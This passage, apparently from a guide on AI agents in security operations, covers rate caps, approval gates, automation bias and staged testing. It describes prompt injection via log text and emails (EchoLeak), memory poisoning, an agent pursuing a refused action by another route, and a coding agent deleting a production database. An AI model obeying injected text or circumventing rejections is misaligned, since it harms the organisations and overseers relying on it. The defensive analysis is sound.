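An average error rate is a poor guide to the risk of the AI wrongly isolating many laptops on the same day. If the AI had a 1% chance of wrongly isolating each of 2,000 laptops on any given day, and its errors were independent, it would isolate about 20 a day. If the errors instead all came from bad indicators, and each day had a 1% chance of one that matched every laptop, the average would still be 20 a day, but a typical hundred days would include 99 with no errors and one with 2,000. A 30-day test would then have a 74% chance of finding no errors.

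With a cap of five isolations an hour, the gateway isolates five laptops at 9:00 and five at 10:00. If an analyst finds the bad indicator at 10:30 and cancels the waiting requests, ten employees have lost part of their morning. At the earlier figure of $2,000 per wrongful isolation, the mistake costs the company $20,000 instead of $4 million.

The cap of five isolations an hour helps only if someone uses the extra time to investigate. On its own, it would allow 120 isolations a day, or 840 a week, although leadership's limit is five wrongful ones. The gateway should therefore alert an analyst the first time it holds back a request. A lower daily cap could then suspend automatic isolation until someone has investigated. The gateway also has to keep one count for all agents. Otherwise, if 20 agents each read a count of four at the same moment and each isolates a laptop, the total rises to 24.

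Now suppose the alerts are right and each infected laptop infects one more every hour. With 20 infected laptops at 9:00, the gateway isolates five, and the remaining 15 become 30 by 10:00. The gateway isolates five more each hour, but there are still 50 at 11:00 and 90 at noon. Without the cap, the AI could have isolated all 20 at 9:00. In this simple model, a cap of five an hour can end an outbreak only if it starts with fewer than ten infected laptops.

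The evidence behind the requests may help distinguish a false alarm from an outbreak, which the gateway can't do by counting them. If all 2,000 requests cite only the same indicator, an analyst can examine one of the first five laptops and then cancel or approve the remaining requests together. If many laptops also show separate signs of attack, such as encrypted files or attempts to log in to other machines, the analyst has good reason to raise the cap under a pre-approved emergency permission.

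An attacker who learns about the cap may try to use it up by setting off decoy alerts on five unimportant laptops each hour. Handling requests in order of likely damage instead of arrival makes this harder. Reserving part of the allowance for the most serious cases also helps.

### Automated responses that disrupted businesses

In 2017, a faulty rule caused Webroot's antivirus product to treat Windows system files as malware and quarantine them, which left computers unusable. iTnews' *Webroot bricks Windows PCs after flagging system files as malware* reported that the error had spread for only 13 minutes. Webroot's first fix required customers to override the quarantine for each affected file. One customer with more than 3,000 client sites said this was impossible, and Webroot warned that uninstalling the product would make the files unrecoverable. Each quarantine was reversible in principle,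 but Webroot had no ready way to reverse thousands at once.

In April 2025, false alarms about leaked passwords locked people out of Microsoft Entra ID, the service many organisations use for employee logins. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) reports that the lockouts affected many users in various organisations, including people who did not log in with passwords. The cause is less clear, because administrators noticed a newly installed Microsoft component for revoking credentials, while Microsoft described an internal mistake in logging users' tokens. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that Microsoft gave users different explanations.

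*An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) traces one lockout through the audit log. The vendor's MACE component appeared in the organisation's system at 05:00:42 and acted on the account at 05:01. A cap on the organisation's own agents would not have applied, because the component acted under its own identity. A SOC therefore has to identify which vendor components can act without passing through its gateway.

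A protected-asset list can also leave out things nobody thought to include. On 30 April 2026, an update made Microsoft Defender treat legitimate DigiCert root certificates as malware. Computers use root certificates to check that websites and software are genuine. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* reports that Defender quarantined two of them, and TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* says their removal disrupted trust relationships on affected systems. Rollback was easier than in the Webroot case. In *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*, Hanspal (2026) told DigiCert's customers that a further Defender update should restore the certificates automatically.

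None of these accounts attributes the error to an AI agent. Public reports of an agent in a SOC causing an outage through a mistaken response are hard to find, perhaps because few agents have had the power to cause one or because companies don't publish such mistakes. The closest agent failure in Sotiropoulos' presentation occurred in software development, where a Replit coding agent deleted a production database during a maintenance task nobody had requested.

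*Patching in the AI age* (The Straits Times, 2026) tentatively links outages to hurried security patches. That problem is separate from automated response, which acts on a suspected attack rather than fixing weaknesses before attackers use them.

### Milder actions

Many alerts warrant a less drastic response than isolation. If the AI flags a login session as possibly stolen, it can revoke the tokens that keep the user signed in. The real user then has to log in again, which might take a minute. Revoking the tokens locks out a thief who has only the stolen session, although some applications may accept the session until it expires. It doesn't stop a thief who can log in again because they also have the password and can pass the second security check.

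Another option is to reduce an account's privileges. For two hours, an administrator could lose the right to create accounts but still read email. A payroll employee could view bank details but not change them. This works well when the AI can identify which privilege an attacker would need, but badly if the account gets that privilege from more than one source, such as membership of two groups.

The gateway could block a suspicious laptop's connections to other laptops while leaving email and video meetings available. This would slow malware that spreads between laptops but would not stop an attacker from stealing files through an ordinary web connection. Blocking a single suspicious program is even less disruptive, but it works only if the attacker has not already started another.

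A SOC can justify these actions on weaker evidence because a mistake does less harm. It can also use them for requests that the cap holds back. In the outbreak, the gateway could isolate five laptops and block the other 15 from connecting to their neighbours.

Milder actions also need caps. If 2,000 employees have to log in again at 9 a.m. on Monday, some will have lost the phone they need for the second check, and the help desk will get their calls all at once. The Entra lockouts began with credential revocation, which sounds much less disruptive than blocking an account.

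### Text that steers the AI

An attacker can influence an agent through the logs it reads, without access to its prompt or a valid login. Security logs contain text that outsiders choose, such as the username typed in a failed login, the name of an uploaded file or the description that a browser sends to a website. If that text works as a prompt injection, it might cause the agent to close the alert, isolate the wrong machine or reveal data through an outside lookup.

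EchoLeak is an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant that requires little from the victim. In the variant that Sotiropoulos describes, the attacker sends an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot also sends earlier messages and attachments to the attacker, even though the user never clicks a link. A SOC agent that summarises reported emails reads much more hostile text than an ordinary office assistant, because people report emails that look suspicious.

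A malicious log entry can affect an agent after the conversation ends if the agent has a memory. For example, the log entry could lead the agent to save a note that a certain address belongs to the backup provider. Weeks later, the agent may close an alert about that address because of that note. Sophos compares a poisoned memory entry to a backdoor. Each memory entry should record its source and expire, and text from an outsider should never become a permanent rule without review.

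SOCs can filter incoming text for likely instructions, mark it as untrusted data and pass the agent only the fields it needs. But an attacker can rephrase an instruction to avoid the filter, and removing too much text may destroy evidence. The agencies say such input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks. Researchers have proposed stronger designs, such as CaMeL, which prevents untrusted text from changing the agent's plan. According to Sophos, no mainstream agent software has adopted it.

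Separating reading from acting is a stronger defence that is available now. The agencies recommend distinct roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. In a SOC, the reader could examine the email but have no tool that changes anything. The actuator would never see the email, only a short form from the reader with a device identifier, a verdict from a fixed list and references to log entries. However, a free-text comment box on the form could let the attacker's instructions through.

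Even with this separation, the reader's verdict can be wrong. A successful injection could still produce a correctly completed request to isolate an innocent employee's laptop. The gateway should therefore check at least one piece of evidence that the attacker could not have written, such as a malware detection on the laptop itself. The reader also needs limits on outgoing connections, because it can leak what it reads even if it cannot change anything.

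The agencies would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. For a containment agent, this rule also has to cover indirect routes. If the agent can edit the protected-asset list, raise the cap or create a second agent with wider permissions, it can exceed its limits without changing its own privileges. The agencies would also deny agents write access to logs and hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Otherwise, an attacker could misuse an agent and then use it to delete the evidence.

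### OWASP's ten agent risks

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announces a list of ten risks for AI agents of every kind, drawn up with input from hundreds of contributors. The table applies the list to a SOC, using invented examples.

| OWASP risk | Example in a SOC | A useful limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | A phishing email steers the agent into closing the alert about it | Separate reader and actuator |
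| Tool misuse | The agent isolates an entire office | Rate cap |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A triage agent uses a containment agent's key | Separate identities |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tampered lookup tool returns instructions | Approved tools and versions |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a script from a malware sample | No general "run script" command |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false note marks an attacker's address as safe | Sources and expiry dates for notes |
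| Insecure inter-agent communication | A forged message orders an isolation | Signed messages |
| Cascading failures | One false alert starts several playbooks | A shared cap across playbooks |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident summary wins an analyst's approval | Original evidence beside the summary |
| Rogue agents | An agent continues after finishing its task | Stop switch |

The announcement names real incidents for six of the ten risks but gives no frequencies, so a SOC can't use the list to decide which risk is most likely. Cascading failures, the entry closest to the 2,000-laptop example, is one of the four without a named incident. Sotiropoulos illustrates it with a hypothetical detection agent that mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack. Other defence agents accept its alert as authoritative, and their playbooks shut down systems and isolate networks. Each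 step may follow the rules despite the initial mistake, because no agent checks the first conclusion against the original traffic.

### Whether several agents give independent votes

The agencies recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. For example, isolating an ordinary laptop might require three agents to agree, while stopping the payment server would require the same agreement and then an analyst's approval.

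The benefit of requiring several agents to approve a request depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three agents wrongly approves 10% of bad requests. If their errors are independent, all three approve only 0.1% of bad requests. If they always make the same errors, the rate stays at 10%, however many agents vote.

Agents built on the same model probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose a shared weakness makes all three agents approve the same 8% of bad requests, and independent errors bring each agent's total to 10%. Requiring all three to agree reduces wrongful approvals only from 10% to about 8%. Adding more agents built on the same model would hardly help, because they would share the weakness.

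Elastic observed that a model can answer the same alert differently on different runs, so combining several votes may remove some random errors. But if the model has learned that a harmless administrative tool is malicious, it will tend to repeat that error in every vote. Different models may also share such errors because their training data can overlap, and they will all be misled if they read the same false log entry.

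In Tsegai and colleagues' triage tests, the extra agents debated a conclusion instead of voting, so the tests do not measure how independent agents' votes would be. A SOC could measure this by giving its agents known bad requests and counting how often they approve the same ones. If two agents each approve ten out of 100 and their errors are independent, they should both approve the same request about once. If they both approve eight of the same requests, the second vote adds little.

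Requiring all three agents to agree also blocks some justified isolations. If each agent independently approves 90% of them, all three approve only about 73%. The agencies warn that a compromised agent can exploit consensus mechanisms, for example by feeding the others false information before they vote.

Giving the agents different evidence is better than only giving them different names. One could examine activity on the laptop while another checks network records, and ordinary software could look for an approved change that explains both. In the case of the bad indicator, three agents reading the same threat feed would probably all vote to isolate the 2,000 laptops. A simple check of whether the suspicious address belonged to the company's video-meeting software would be more useful than adding a fourth agent to the vote.

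## Human approval and where it fails

An approval gate holds an AI agent's command until a person approves it. For example, an agent may find signs of an attacker on the payment server at 2 a.m. and try to stop the server. A wrongful stop could cost $500,000, so the gateway holds the command for approval. The gate protects the company only if the approver has enough information to recognise a bad request and enough time to consider that information.

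### From request to decision

The SOC first has to decide which actions go to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a pattern in which software blocks actions on a forbidden list, runs those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. An action that nobody anticipated therefore waits for approval.

Whether an action needs approval can also depend on its size or the device involved. Appel, who blogs about Microsoft's security products, notes that Microsoft's tool for removing malicious email can clean up a group of similar messages by itself but needs approval if the group exceeds 10,000. Microsoft's *Review remediation actions following an automated investigation* describes device groups for which an analyst must approve every remedial action. Administrators can also switch off automated response for a device group, though Microsoft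 advises against it.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing the approver a plain description of the action, how easily it can be undone, and the agent's reasons. But according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production consist of a raw command on a single line. Such a command can hide what it will do. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a command appears to run a routine setup script, but approving it permits any code inside the script.

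For the payment server, the approver needs to know which services will stop, what each minute of downtime costs and whether a milder action would be enough. The screen should also link to the original logs, because a summary may leave out what matters. Banstola and colleagues cite a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details or contained factual errors. If the agent overlooked evidence in reaching its conclusion, its summary will probably omit that evidence too.

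*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* would let the approver modify a request as well as approve or reject it. An analyst could then cut the server's outgoing connections but keep payments running. The gateway has to check the modified command as if it were new. Rejections need a defined scope. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent continued by another approach. If an analyst refuses to stop the payment server, the agent should not be able to get the same result by disabling the account that the server runs under.

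Microsoft's *View and manage actions in the Action center* specifies that only people with the appropriate permissions may approve or reject an action. When the AI is at Level 1 in Mohsin and colleagues' scheme, a tier 2 analyst must approve isolating a machine or locking down an account. A tier 2 analyst can judge the signs of an attack on the payment server but may not know what an outage would cost, so the SOC also needs a manager on call who can speak for the business.

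### If nobody answers

The approver may be asleep, busy with another incident or locked out by the attack. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that the agent pause if nobody responds, and that the screen make this clear. Pausing is sensible for an office assistant waiting to send an email, but in a SOC it may let an attacker continue for the rest of the night. The table compares three defaults for the payment server if nobody looks at the request until 7 a.m.

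| Default | If the alarm is false | If the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | No outage | The attacker has five more hours |
| Act | A five-hour outage, at $250,000 an hour | The server stays isolated |
| Act briefly, then release unless someone confirms | An outage of a few minutes | The attacker can continue after the release |

Temporary containment is useful only if somebody is likely to respond before it expires. According to the earlier cost comparison, stopping the payment server without approval makes sense only if a mistaken stop lasts less than ten minutes. For a temporary stop, that limit applies only if an analyst always responds in time. If an analyst responds in time in only half of cases, the limit falls below five minutes. If nobody is going to respond, the stop causes an outage and only delays the attack.

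Isolating a laptop by default is reasonable when its owner is asleep, because keeping it isolated until morning causes almost no disruption. A SOC without night staff needs a milder default for the payment server. Aaron Bugal of Sophos told PCQuest that some protective steps can start before an investigation ends, such as restricting a suspicious process or preventing a user from opening more sessions. He acknowledged that these steps may disrupt legitimate work.

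An attacker who knows that unanswered requests expire can set off dozens of false alarms so that the real request expires unread. If the agent instead acts on unanswered requests, the attacker can use the same false alarms to make it shut down the business. Handling the requests with the most at stake first helps, as it does with the rate cap. The gate should also call a second person if the first doesn't respond within a few minutes.

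A late approval also needs a fresh check. If the analyst clicks "approve" at 2:40, the gateway should first confirm that the evidence still holds and that nobody has already dealt with the server.

### Supervision and audit instead of approval

A person can also supervise an agent as it acts, or audit its actions afterwards. Both avoid the wait for approval, but they let some mistakes take effect.

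Supervision works when an action takes long enough for someone to interrupt it. If an agent moves 5,000 emails into quarantine over an hour, a supervisor has time to notice that they are all invoices. Isolating a server takes seconds, so the supervisor can only reverse it afterwards. Supervisors also lose track of a system when they rarely have to intervene. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who shift from doing a task to watching it lose their awareness of the situation, which makes it hard to step in suddenly. Their position paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment.

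An audit can stop a mistake from recurring, but it comes too late to prevent the first one. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions a day, three of them wrong, and an analyst audits a random 10%. The chance that the sample includes at least one mistake is 27% for a day and 89% for a week. Audits therefore suit actions such as quarantining email, because the messages can still be restored a week later. They are a poor substitute for approval when a single mistake could stop the payment server. Bugal considers reviews of completed investigations especially important in the first 90 to 180 days of a deployment.

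### 300 requests a day

If a SOC receives 300 approval requests a day and each takes four minutes to review, the reviews take 20 analyst-hours, or two and a half eight-hour shifts with no breaks or other work. If the SOC can spare only two analyst-hours, each request gets 24 seconds. An analyst can read a short summary in that time but can hardly open the logs, ask the system owner about planned maintenance and decide.

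Even one analyst on duty 24 hours a day would not be enough for prompt answers. At 300 requests a day, an average of 12.5 arrive each hour and take 50 minutes to review. But requests do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, each waits an average of ten minutes before its review begins, and much longer when an attack or a faulty rule produces a cluster. A second analyst on duty would cut the average wait to less than a minute, but the SOC would then be paying for 48 analyst-hours a day to get 20 hours of reviews. It would need to give the analysts other work that they can drop whenever a request arrives.

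People respond to such workloads by reading less. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were busy. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that human review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents. In 80 of those reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and some users had chosen that setting to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Both papers concern general-purpose agents, but a SOC analyst with 300 requests has the same incentive to skip reviews.

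Asking people about fewer actions does not guarantee that they will refuse the bad ones. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some users wrote rules that let an agent take certain actions alone and required it to ask about others. Under these rules, the agent took 148 overreaching actions, 133 of which users had approved. These users saw fewer prompts about overreaching actions than users of the other designs but approved more of those actions, so fatigue may not fully explain why people approve them.

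The SOC can reduce the workload by approving similar requests as a group, if they have the same cause. It can also approve a plan instead of every step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* lists tools that do this. But Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. Approving a plan is safe only if separate software stops the agent when it departs from it.

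### How analysts respond when the AI is wrong

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether security analysts catch an AI's mistakes. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent he tested. In the trial, 167 outside security analysts each classified 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A control group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation, with the emails it had labelled malicious at the top of the queue. The remaining 59 got the emails in the same order but did not know that it came from an AI. Analysts earned more for accuracy and speed.

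The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono introduced errors by reversing some verdicts and attaching plausible explanations. Each analyst received one attack the agent had supposedly cleared and one harmless email it had supposedly flagged. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts how often the agent was right.

| Email | Error rate with the AI's verdict | Error rate without AI |
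|---|---:|---:|
| Attack that the AI wrongly cleared | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless email that the AI wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% |
| Attack that the AI correctly flagged | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless email that the AI correctly cleared | 14% | 35% |

Analysts who saw the AI's verdict were nearly three times as likely as those who didn't to miss an attack that the AI had cleared. This is strong evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without checking it enough. Some of the difference may come from the order of the emails, since analysts who saw the verdict had the attack later in their queue, among the emails the AI had cleared.

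The verdicts also helped analysts avoid false alarms. For the 19 harmless emails that the AI correctly cleared, analysts with AI made about four fewer mistakes per queue. They also missed an average of 0.29 more attacks per queue, so they avoided about 14 false alarms for each extra missed attack. That trade is worthwhile only if a missed attack does less harm than 14 false alarms.

Bono argues instead that analysts should review only the emails the AI flags, because they tend to agree when it clears one. Under that arrangement, analysts found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute if the agent made no mistakes, and 3.1 times as many in his pessimistic scenario. But analysts who saw the AI's verdict still caught 54% of the attacks it had wrongly cleared, and those who didn't see the verdict caught 83%. Nobody would catch these attacks if the SOC hid the cleared emails. To find such mistakes,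 a SOC could show analysts a sample of cleared emails without the AI's verdict.

The result for wrongly flagged emails is more relevant to approval gates. Both groups judged about half of these emails malicious, with no significant difference between them, so the trial does not show that analysts simply accepted the AI's flags. But if judging an email malicious had meant approving its deletion, human review would have stopped only about half of the mistakes. Bono used only five such emails, and they may have been unusually hard to judge.

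Other experiments suggest that expertise helps. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public did an identification task with AI advice. On easy questions where the advice was wrong, the predicted rate of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did their own kind of work, and the review suggests that many other participants had little reason to check the AI carefully. Bono's analysts were professionals with a financial incentive, so his trial is a reason not to rely too much on this explanation.

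The way the AI explains its verdict also affects how accurately people classify alerts. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students each classified 16 simulated alerts. Accuracy was 65% with only a display of the AI's confidence, 71% with a short written explanation, and 78% when participants could see what would have changed the verdict. Accuracy was highest, at 82%, with a confidence display and an optional written explanation. Participants worked fastest with the written explanation alone, but novices tended to trust it too much. The study was small, and Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, did not test a version without explanations. Still, the results suggest that an approval screen should show evidence that could prove the AI wrong, even if it takes a few seconds longer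 to read.

### What analysts ask language models

A field study of analysts is more reassuring, but it involved a much less powerful tool. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire sent to GPT-4 over ten months in 2023 and 2024. About 31% of the queries were about commands, often what a command did, and 22% were requests for help with writing. The researchers conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and made the important decisions themselves.

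Singh and colleagues studied what analysts asked, not whether the answers affected their decisions. An analyst given a wrong explanation of a command may dismiss a real attack without ever asking the model for a verdict. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's internal systems, so it could not have isolated a machine or requested permission to do so. The study therefore provides little evidence of how analysts would treat an agent that presents a finished investigation with an "approve" button.

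Several earlier Microsoft studies measured productivity. In a 2023 trial summarised by Ndichu and colleagues, 149 novices using Microsoft's Security Copilot assistant were 25.9% faster and 7% more accurate, but the trial was neither blinded nor peer-reviewed. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024) reports a 34.5% improvement in accuracy among administrators, not SOC analysts. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), organisations that adopted the assistant resolved incidents about 30% faster, but other changes could explain some of the gain. Despite these average gains, analysts may have done worse in cases where the AI was wrong.

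### The dispute over approving each action

In IT-Online, Sasha Slankamenac argues that requiring a person to approve every step tends to restore the delay that automation was meant to remove. He would have people set policy and thresholds and approve important decisions. Dan Petrillo, whose firm BlueVoyant sells security services, is more cautious. In Rowe's article, he argues that AI can draw wrong conclusions, so people need to validate complex or unfamiliar cases and be accountable for both decisions and their execution.

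Petrillo and Slankamenac probably agree about the payment server, since Slankamenac also wants explicit approval for some far-reaching actions. They differ more on narrow containment. Slankamenac would let an agent isolate a single laptop when the evidence is clear, while Petrillo wants humans to keep control of responses.

SOC staff disagree about whether AI should respond to threats without human approval. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. One analyst considered automated responses too risky. Another thought delay was the greater risk, because an administrator could unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Most participants preferred AI that assists people to AI that acts alone.

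The argument that approval takes too long has good support. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* quotes Matt Bromiley, an instructor at SANS, on an intrusion in which the attacker went from exploring the network to spreading through it within minutes. With 300 requests a day and one analyst on duty, the average ten-minute wait could by itself give such an attacker enough time to spread. But the delay depends on staffing and the number of requests, so it doesn't justify removing approval from a decision that comes up twice a month.

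Setting policy in advance also has limits. In the experiment on permission rules, users who wrote their own rules had weaker protection than users who approved actions in the ordinary way. People find it hard to foresee every case when they write a rule. A SOC can test its rules on past incidents, which those users presumably could not do, but it will still miss some cases.

Petrillo's argument that AI makes mistakes is also well supported. In the SANS survey of 536 professionals that Help Net Security reports, two thirds said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year. But human approval corrects a mistake only if the approver knows or can find out something the AI missed. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that a language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft. Anyone who knew the backup schedule could have refused a request to stop the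 backups. An approver who sees only the AI's evidence has much less to add, as the wrongly flagged emails in Bono's trial suggest.

Accountability is a weaker reason for approving every action. Thurner and colleagues report that analysts may feel less personally responsible when they share a decision with an AI. An approval click can therefore put a name in the record without anyone having made a real decision. The SOC should in any case name the person who authorised each type of action, and that person can answer for it without anyone having to approve individual actions at 2 a.m.

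The evidence favours human approval for a small number of consequential actions, when the approver has the time and means to make an independent check. For an ordinary laptop, a tested automatic rule with a cap and a quick release is usually better than a hurried human approval, though no study has compared the two arrangements in a working SOC. This conclusion is closer to Slankamenac's position.

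A common compromise is to require human approval at first and remove it as the AI builds a good record. The security vendor Exaforce recommends this in Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*. The record has to consist of verified outcomes, because a high approval rate or a low override rate may only mean that nobody is checking.

### Loss of skill

An approver must be able to investigate without the AI in order to recognise its mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As a system does more of the work, its operators get less practice, but they still have to take over when something unusual happens. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same problem now affects people who oversee AI agents.

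Practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues rated over-reliance as the highest of five AI risks. A few admitted they did not always verify AI output. One analyst compared the likely loss of skill to people forgetting how to read a paper map. A SOC manager described how over-reliance could develop: the tool works, someone skips a review because it is easier, and eventually the AI makes more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

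Junior analysts may never acquire the skills in the first place. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) predicts that if AI does all the ticket triage and log analysis, the industry will lose the work that trains future experts, though it does not measure this loss. AI may also help beginners learn. The security chief of one large company told Thurner and colleagues that an AI training tool had made onboarding much faster, but this does not show that the new analysts could investigate an intrusion if the tool failed.

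**Unaided practice** gives analysts a chance to keep these skills. Each analyst could investigate five alerts a week without seeing the AI's conclusions, then compare their own with them. At 30 minutes per alert, this takes two and a half hours, or about 6% of a 40-hour week. Some of the alerts should come from past incidents whose cause the SOC knows, because the analyst and the AI may agree on a wrong answer.

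For requests that can wait a few minutes, the gate can withhold the AI's verdict until the analyst has recorded a first opinion. Singh and colleagues note that such delays can reduce over-reliance on AI advice but may lead people to use it too little. The delay would also be a bad idea in a fast-moving attack.

**Planted errors** show whether approvers are still checking. Suppose a SOC adds three false requests a day to the 300 real ones, each with a mistake that a careful analyst could find. If analysts refuse 45 of the 60 planted over 20 days, the estimated detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%. The extra reviews take 12 minutes a day. The gateway must recognise the planted requests and never carry them out, even if an analyst approves them. The planted mistakes should also resemble real ones, because analysts may otherwise learn to spot obvious fakes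 without getting better at checking genuine requests.

The results should lead to training or a smaller workload. If managers use them to punish individuals, analysts may protect themselves by refusing too many requests, which lets real attacks continue. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating people through oversight duties and training them to recognise fatigue.

**A required reason for approving** deliberately slows the analyst down. The analyst might have to select the log entry that best supports the action and confirm that no planned maintenance explains it. A free-text box makes it easy to type "looks fine", and a reason that the AI has already filled in makes it easy to click through. If each reason takes 20 seconds, 300 requests add 100 minutes of work a day, so a SOC that is already short of time should ask for reasons only when a mistake would do serious harm.

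## Testing the AI before and during use

A SOC needs to know how often an AI is wrong before letting it close alerts or isolate laptops on its own. A vendor can't supply that figure, because it depends on the SOC's own alerts, logs and staff. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to test an AI in their own environment, with noisy data, incomplete information and malicious activity, but doesn't specify test stages or pass marks.

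### Five stages, from replay to wider action

One workable approach is to test the AI in stages, giving it a little more influence at each stage. The table applies this to an agent intended to isolate staff laptops at the invented company with 10,000 alerts a day. The pass marks are examples.

| Stage | Data needed | Pass mark | What sends the AI back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past incidents | Logs from 60 attacks and from an ordinary week | Catches at least 59 attacks | Two or more misses: engineers change the AI and start again |
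| Shadow mode | Four weeks of live alerts, analysts' own verdicts and 60 planted attacks | Catches at least 59 planted attacks; would have wrongly isolated at most 12 laptops | Failing either mark: back to replay |
| Recommendations only | Eight weeks of analysts' decisions, including some on planted wrong advice | Analysts refuse at least three quarters of the wrong advice | Failing the mark: back to shadow mode |
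| Limited action | Four weeks of night-time isolations, each with a verified outcome | At most 12 wrongful isolations | Failing the mark, or isolating one protected machine: back to recommendations |
| Wider action | The same data for each new group of machines or hours | The same marks for each group | Failing a mark: back to the earlier limits |

**Replay** means feeding the AI the logs of an old incident to see whether it would have caught the attack. The AI must see only what was available when the alert arrived. If it can look up the attacker's address in a threat feed that lists the address because of that incident, the feed reveals the answer. Replay also overstates how well the AI detects attacks, because a SOC has incident files only for attacks that somebody discovered. Few SOCs have 60 such files, and the Illinois centre had only 11 that matched its alert data. Engineers can reach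 60 by adding recordings of attacks that they run in a test network.

**In shadow mode**, the AI runs on live data, and its decisions are recorded but have no effect. This exposes it to alerts that nobody selected for a test, such as the burst that follows a software update. The AI in the invented example would fail at this stage because it would make about a hundred wrongful isolations a day. If engineers then made it wait for two independent signs of an attack, they would have to repeat the replay to see which attacks the stricter rule misses.

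The pass mark of 12 comes from leadership's limit of five wrongful isolations a week, or 20 in four weeks. An AI that averages more than five a week could still stay below 20 in a lucky month. If it makes 12 or fewer mistakes in four weeks, the SOC can be 95% confident that its average is below five a week, provided the mistakes are independent. One bad indicator that matches 2,000 laptops would break that assumption, so the rate cap has to stay in place even after the AI passes.

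Analysts shouldn't see the AI's verdicts during shadow mode, because their own verdicts would no longer be independent of the AI's. Someone also has to investigate a sample of the alerts that analysts normally never reach, because those have no human verdict for comparison. Shadow mode can't test the isolation itself, for example whether the release command still reaches an isolated laptop.

**When the AI starts making recommendations**, the test covers the analysts and the AI together. Because of the automation bias that Bono found, an AI that did well in shadow mode could still make a SOC worse. A high approval rate proves little. Elastic cites figures from the AI developer Anthropic showing that users of its coding tool approved 93% of permission prompts. Elastic suggests comparing the outcomes of quick and careful approvals, which is a better use of the same records.

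**Limited action** covers one narrow case, in this example ordinary laptops at night. Someone has to check whether each isolation was right without relying on the AI's summary. The stage ends if even one protected machine is isolated, because the gateway should have prevented it. The fault is then probably in the gateway or the asset inventory, and a more accurate model would not fix it.

The centre should **widen what the AI may do** one step at a time, such as by adding daytime hours or a second office. A good record with laptops is weak evidence of how well the AI will handle disabling accounts. The engineer on duty should be able to move the AI back a stage immediately, but moving it forward should require the same approval as the original permission.

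The live stages before wider action take 16 weeks, and during that time attackers face the slower human response. A SOC can reasonably shorten these stages for a low-regret action, such as blocking an address that nobody uses.

### Why agreement with analysts misleads

The share of alerts on which the AI and the analysts agree in shadow mode can be misleading. If 95% of alerts are harmless, an AI that always answers "harmless" agrees with accurate analysts 95% of the time but misses every real threat. Approval gates would not expose this failure either because, as Elastic points out, an agent that calls every alert a false positive never takes an action that needs approval.

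Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each judge gives each answer. In the 95% example, analysts answer "harmless" 95% of the time and the AI does so every time, so by chance they would agree on "harmless" in 0.95 × 1 = 95% of cases and never on "attack". Observed agreement is also 95%, so kappa is 0, whereas perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1.

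Kappa helps detect an AI that does nothing, but it can be badly misleading about which of two working AIs is safer. The next table compares three AIs at the invented company, assuming the analysts' verdicts are all correct.

| AI | Agreement | Kappa | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
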